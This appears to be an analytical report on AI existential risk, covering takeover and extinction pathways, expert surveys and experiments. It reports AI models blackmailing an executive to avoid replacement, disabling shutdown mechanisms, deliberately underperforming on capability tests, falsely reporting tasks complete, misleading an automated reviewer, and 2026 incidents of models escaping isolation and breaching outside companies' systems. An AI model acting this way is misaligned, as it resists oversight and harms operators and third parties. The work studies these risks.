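By the fifth failure, a local fault could have become a disaster. The power cut disrupts communications, so repair crews can't coordinate and the power stays off for longer. Water supplies, food deliveries and hospitals then begin to fail. If these failures spread across several continents, millions of people might die.

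The example gives no reason why the sixth barrier would fail. A power cut wouldn't kill farmers who have never had electricity, and it wouldn't stop the survivors from rebuilding the grid. Throughout their analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for this last step.

A catastrophe can happen without all six failures occurring in order. Human misuse, for instance, can cause one without any failure of alignment. Several barriers can also fail for the same reason. If the company's monitoring software runs on the same AI model as the system it monitors, both may miss the same fault, so nobody can estimate the overall risk by simply multiplying six separate failure rates. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these probabilities, but they reject the idea that advanced AI inevitably leads to extinction, because one sufficiently effective barrier can stop the sequence if it acts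 in time.

### If an AI system already had control

A takeover would remove the last two barriers together. Engineers couldn't intervene against a system that controlled the army and the power supply, and survivors couldn't rebuild without its permission. This is the basis of the main objection to the RAND study, which is that an AI system could take control without killing everyone and then have unlimited time to kill the survivors.

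Attackers have many times gained control of a population by killing relatively few people. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered soon afterwards, although the country had about nine million inhabitants. An AI system that had forced the whole world to surrender wouldn't need a pathogen that reached every island at once. It could search for isolated communities for centuries, or cut off their food.

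Most of the obstacles the RAND team identified concern secrecy and the speed at which survivors would react, so the objection is correct that they would hardly hinder a system that nobody could resist. But the objection is then about takeover rather than weapons, and it is only as strong as the case that AI could take over the whole world and keep it. Germany lost control of the Netherlands within five years because other countries still had armies. An AI system would have unlimited time only if no rival remained, including other AI systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control, Axios reported in September 2026, so the objection concerns more capable ones.

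Unlimited time also doesn't give an AI system a reason to kill anyone. If it took power because people might switch it off, it would have less reason to kill them once they no longer could.

### How many people would die in a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He warns that the subject is very speculative and that he wrote the notes quickly.

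Greenblatt thinks industrial growth would be the largest danger. AI systems might expand their factories and power stations until they boiled the oceans or took apart living things for energy and materials. People would die as a by-product unless the systems had some reason to spare them.

AI systems might spare people for even a very weak reason, because doing so would take little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. They might still destroy the natural world and keep people in a shelter.

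He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Training might leave them with some concern for people. More speculatively, they might expect to meet aliens who would reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, compete so fiercely that none could slow down without falling behind, or never act on the motive. This gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%. He raises the figure a little because some systems might care a great deal about people or have no interest in rapid growth.

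His estimates for each cause of death, all assuming a takeover, are as follows.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die (including extinction) |
| Killing people to gain or keep power | 5%, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average |
| A motive to kill people, or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths (including extinction) |

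If the three causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die on average in the cases without extinction, so the average across all cases is about half of all people.

The result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. A reader who replied to Greenblatt thought the chance that AI would care even a little was no more than 10–15%. At 15%, this slight care would save most people in only 12% of takeovers, and most people would die in the other 88%. The reader argued that alignment research good enough to make AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

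That reply rules out partial success too quickly. People who clear a forest sometimes leave a small reserve for the animals, even though they don't care enough about them to leave the forest alone. Training might give an AI system a similarly weak concern for people, but nobody has shown that it would, and the concern might be for something that only resembles a human being. In an earlier debate, *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter also thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50% than to 99%. These are all personal judgements, so they can't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right to expect everyone to die, but they show that people can take the risk of a takeover seriously without accepting that extinction would almost certainly follow.

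### Which endpoint is most likely?

Of the three endpoints, permanent disempowerment has the most support. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, Greenblatt's estimates imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route and a 7.5% chance that people survive without power. With the reader's much lower estimate of AI's concern for people, extinction would be the more likely of the two, so the numbers alone are a weak basis for the ranking.

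A better reason is that disempowering people requires less than killing them all. An AI system that had taken over would still have to kill everyone, whether deliberately or through indifference. People could also lose power gradually, without any attack or takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work. Lee agrees that an AI system could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers.

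Those workers could refuse to repair the power stations, so they might regain control. Disempowerment would become much harder to reverse as AI approached self-sufficiency, which is also when AI could first kill everyone without destroying itself. The difference in dates therefore overstates how much easier disempowerment would be than extinction. It would still be easier, because a self-sufficient system could leave people alive and powerless forever without doing anything more.

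Irreversible collapse has the least direct support. An AI system that still needed human industry would probably fail along with it, and would then be unable to stop the survivors from recovering. A self-sufficient system could stop them, but then they would also have lost control to AI. Without such a system, the most likely way for a collapse to become permanent is the one RAND describes, in which a small and weakened population goes extinct in a later disaster.

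## Expert surveys and forecasts: which pathways are thought likely

Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths in a takeover is one researcher's judgement, while surveys collect the judgements of many people. A few surveys cover which pathway respondents expect as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Dividing the risk among the pathways

The survey that asked about pathways most directly dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide 100% among an "other" category and five scenarios:

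- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book of that name.
- *Influence-seeking systems*: many AI systems gain influence and eventually take over, as in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- *Easily measured goals*: people permanently lose influence through the quieter failure in the first half of the same essay.
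- *War*: AI makes a war between people more likely or more destructive, and the war becomes an existential catastrophe.
- *Misuse*: someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.

The five scenarios came out about equal. Their medians were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%.

An even result like this could mean that everyone was undecided, or that equally large camps were each sure of a different answer. On average, responses were between 9 and 18 percentage points away from the typical answer, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been zero if everyone had given the same answers, and about 28 points if six equal camps had each put 100% on a different scenario. About three-quarters of the respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Few respondents were very confident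 in their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. So even specialists in AI safety and governance thought that about half of the risk lay elsewhere. Most of them (69%) had also lowered their figure for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. They didn't necessarily find it less plausible, because the shares must add up to 100%, and anyone who became more worried about war had to lower the share of another scenario.

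The organisers defined catastrophe very broadly, including futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently short of what they could have achieved. A reader pointed out that the definition also seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, and the organisers agreed that they should have been clearer. This breadth makes the large share for "other" hard to interpret.

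A February 2026 survey of 59 attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, gives more recent but less direct evidence about the pathways. The organisers asked which risks deserved more resources, and 43 of the 59 (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeovers, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned towards more.

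These answers don't rank the pathways by likelihood, since a pathway can deserve more money because few people work on it. One critic added that the organisers had circulated memos promoting human takeovers as a topic. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up many of those memos themselves, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The result still shows that people who work on AI risk no longer think mainly about rogue AI.

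### How likely is a catastrophe overall?

Katja Grace, who criticised the takeover argument, also leads the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2023 her organisation, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research outlets. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each participant randomly received one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

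Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause this outcome, and the median was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% when the question was whether human inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the last figure ought to be no higher than the first. The change of wording was enough to double the median, though no respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version.

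The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same mean and median. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" is a poor summary of such divided views. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still describes the results as forthcoming.

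The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to make forecasts and then try to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, a figure cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers across participants ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

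The summit attendees gave much higher figures, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so their answers could include the risk of an engineered pandemic or nuclear war unrelated to AI.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
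| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Who answers, and what the question asks

People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already believe that the risk is serious, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, taken before the event began, that asked almost the same question the AI researchers had answered. The audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to come, but it also answered more than two years later, picked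 from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a question that mentioned "unimpeded" AI development. Nobody can tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part, so researchers who were worried about AI might have been overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called these impacts a particular interest.

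This makes it very unlikely that activists produced the 5% figure, but it also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the question before. Someone can be an expert on training neural networks without knowing the arguments about AI takeover. In another survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with ideas like it. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to look for them.

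Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. It also points to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of humanity's gravest dangers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the researchers' main concern.

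The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The London survey is evidence about priorities, and we can't infer from it what probability its respondents would have given. Its response rate was also lower, at 4% according to AI Impacts.

Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment by the tournament's organisers, people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Another group first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who rarely think about tiny probabilities may type a small whole number when they mean "almost certainly not".

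Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which is hard to see as an attempt to express a near-zero risk. And if more thought corrected the mistake, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons to think people meant 5%, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

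AI Impacts combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which is the most important weakness for the question of pathways. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts accepts that they may have given little of their probability to literal extinction. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after people as they exist today were gone. Reporting the 5% as a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what the respondents claimed.

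### A panel on nearer and smaller disasters

Saeri and colleagues ran a larger expert panel in late 2025, with 272 participants and 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's, and may then revise their own. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030.

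"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the existential-risk debate. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A million deaths would be about one in 8,200 people alive today, and $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The panel's figures could all be right even if the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2030 were close to zero.

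The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and designing weapons. Axios reports 21% for people using AI in cyberattacks or as a weapon. The half-point difference is well within the first figure's margin of error, which runs from about 17% to 26%. The two categories also overlap. The first covers misuse as well as misaligned AI, so if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could count in either category. The panel's estimates therefore don't show whether takeover or misuse is more likely, and adding up all 24 probabilities would count many disasters several times.

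Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts what would happen if governments and companies took practical precautions. The number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The experts expected precautions to reduce the risk substantially but not remove it, which fits the residual-risk claim much better than the near-certainty claim. But they were judging a five-year period and disasters from which people could mostly recover.

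Other surveys from 2026 measure attitudes instead of probabilities. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold either view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, so neither result shows how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is.

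### The figures individuals gave in 2026

Most of the figures that reached the public in 2026 came from individuals. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams reported that he said many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the percentage that became attached to his warning came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and publicly supported him.

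*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate alongside those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table adds some of the better-known estimates.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated |
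| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | None stated | Someone builds superintelligence |

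Readers can't rank these people by how worried they are without knowing the conditions attached to their estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Williams thought a coordinated slowdown had a 60% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 5%. His overall estimate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%, which is lower than Irving's. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a higher figure than Hinton, but for a much vaguer outcome that needn't involve anyone's death.

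Paul Christiano gave warnings without a percentage. In September, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Like MIRI's prediction, this depends on the state of alignment research, which people can change. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which one listener could take to mean 20% and another 80%.

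Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that any number is a guess, but his view of the risk is very different from Hinton's. He considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### What the experts disagree about

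Better information about today's AI could settle the dispute only if experts disagree mainly about present facts. Koçak and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing arguments from nearly eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, up to March 2026. They used language models to identify 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and to pair each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

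The models then searched for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others. The table compares the kinds of claim people made with the kinds at the root of their disagreements. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
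| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, though these topics made up less than 40% of what the speakers said. They talked a lot about present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. For example, two people might agree that a model deceived its testers last month, but one expects more capable models to deceive people more skilfully, while the other expects developers to find the cause and fix it.

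The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. The optimists most often replied that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution. The first reply gets weaker as AI improves. The second would still matter if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, but its proponents have to explain why training by trial and error wouldn't produce such drives when evolution did.

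These results come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and language models classified the arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. An earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, also traced their disagreement more to differing views about causes and forecasts than to differing values. The experts' views hardly converged.

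### Can anyone check a forecast of extinction?

We can't check forecasts of human extinction the way we check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can count how often it rained. Human extinction has never happened, and no one would be left to compare the forecasts if it did.

Researchers can check these forecasters' short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take seriously their forecasts of next year's AI capabilities. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about whether capable AI would seek power or whether people could stop it, because they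 can predict test scores without answering either question.

The number of respondents who agree can also be misleading when their opinions aren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, whose answers centred on about 10%. Those models learned from much of the same human writing, including published surveys and essays about p(doom), so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions. The same problem affects people to a lesser extent, especially groups whose members read each other's work.

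Grace argues that the surveys are still useful, because many people once assumed that nobody working on AI worried about extinction. Thousands of answers disprove that assumption. The answers don't establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and policymakers who use a survey figure should expect it to change with the question's wording and the group surveyed.

The surveys also show how far most AI researchers are from Yampolskiy's view. His 99.99% is the risk if someone builds superintelligence, whereas the researchers' 5% also covers the possibility that nobody does, so part of the gap could come from doubts that anyone will. But if a researcher puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence at 50%, they can't consistently put the risk from superintelligence, if it is built, above 10%. A researcher who accepted both the 5% overall risk and Yampolskiy's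 99.99% would have to think there was only about a 5% chance that anyone would ever build it.

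## Experiments and incidents: what present AI systems do

Much of the disagreement among experts is about what training produces, and researchers can partly test this. They can put an AI system in a situation where its goal conflicts with its instructions and count how often it disobeys. Since July 2026 they have also had evidence from unplanned incidents, in which AI systems got into real companies' computers during tests.

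### When goals and instructions conflict

In June 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Aengus Lynch published an experiment on "agentic misalignment". They gave 16 language models from several companies a job as an email assistant at a fictional firm. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the assistant with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved.

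The researchers may have written a story with one obvious ending. The affair and the deadline appeared close together in a short set of emails, and a language model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may continue the plot. A further test gives some evidence against this explanation. When Claude Opus 4 wrote down whether it thought the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. If it had only been acting out a story, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it judged a test. But a model acting out a story might also write that the situation is real.

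The same year, Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs.

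Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous because the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In an earlier version of the experiment, the resistance disappeared once the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Palisade's results also varied greatly with the wording. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models want to survive, but it shows that a model can treat being switched off as an obstacle to its task, as instrumental convergence predicts.

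Both experiments created a crisis on purpose. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a rate of cheating in more ordinary work. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were used to develop training methods that make other language models safer. Each method was scored, and certain shortcuts were banned. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, as human researchers have been known to do. In eight, or 0.5% of all attempts, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Those eight matter most for the takeover argument, though the goal in each case was only a higher score. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

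### Deception in tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February with the backing of more than 30 countries, covers tests in which models hid what they could do. According to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), researchers told models that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities might lead to restrictions, and some models did badly on purpose. In another test, models given unrealistic tasks marked them as complete instead of admitting that they couldn't do them.

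A less alarming explanation is that the warning about restrictions sounded like a hint about which score the researchers wanted. The false reports could come from training that rewarded work for looking finished. But developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, so a misleading result is a problem whatever caused it.

Models are also learning to tell safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This can change how they behave. In Chupilkin's experiment, models became less willing to start a war once he mentioned a test.

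*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the work. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because the researcher knows about it and can use another model. The result can't show whether the models behaved well because they recognised the test or because they had no inclination to sabotage anything.

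A clean result also can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a company that ran the model a million times a day would see about 3,000 cases daily.

### Does AI help novices make a virus?

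The misuse argument depends on what people can do with AI's help, so testing it takes a different kind of experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this question. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy.

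Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

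| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference. Everyone had expected it to help much more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not be able to spot such errors.

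But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

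These figures can replace some of the guesses in the misuse argument. In the earlier example of engineered pathogens, the chance of at least one attempted attack in a given year was about 3%. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.4, the chance would rise to about 4%, and if it multiplied the number by 2.6, to about 8%. Both are far below the 95% for a hundredfold increase.

This is only a rough guide, because the trial measured success at a task, not how many people could carry out an attack. The trial was easier than a real attack because participants received equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who could recognise a model's errors and might gain much more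 from its help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Can AI help to make AI safe?

The cheating agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were doing alignment research, and most of the time they did it well. The study covered ten kinds of failure that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a training method, tried it on a small language model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again.

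The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, with little loss of general ability in mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours of work on average. But the comparison favors the agents, because each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that AI can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for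 a human researcher.

Another of their experiments bears on Yampolskiy's premise that a weaker mind cannot reliably constrain a far stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. This model was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to its 156 on the index of general capability that the researchers used. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. So a weaker AI system can improve the behaviour of a stronger one, at least when the gap is small. Yampolskiy's claim is about a far larger gap, and about control that must last forever, so this experiment doesn't refute him.

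All ten failures were suitable for the agents because a computer could score the results. Much of alignment research has to rely on researchers' judgement, because nobody can quickly test whether a line of research will help with systems that don't exist yet.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge research proposals. Safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The results yielded 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the human researchers and 50% for random guessing. Most of the other models were close to chance, including some of the best at general tasks.

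With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure also calls for some caution, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions, agreement before the discussions was just 53%, and experts who agree can still be wrong. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

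Poor judgement would matter less if people could reliably catch the mistakes, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that often they couldn't. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because an AI system sabotages the work or because nobody finds a solution, though in the second case people would know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then build the next system, wrongly believing it was safe.

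Chen and colleagues also warn that automated safety research could slow down. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. If a more capable system misbehaved only during projects lasting days, each test would take days too, and safety research might fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Automated research therefore lowers the risk from failures that people have already identified and can measure, but does much less to reduce the risk from the hidden, long-term goals on which the takeover argument depends.

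### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found the models had also built their own message board.

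Axios also reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cybersecurity tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. Its models had reached other organisations' real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public code library. The two companies affected didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

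Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that somebody had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so these incidents were not escapes in the same sense. A model told to attack simulated computers may fail to distinguish them from real ones it finds on the same network. This explanation fits the OpenAI models less well, because they had to get past barriers to reach their targets.

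OpenAI responded by suspending reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

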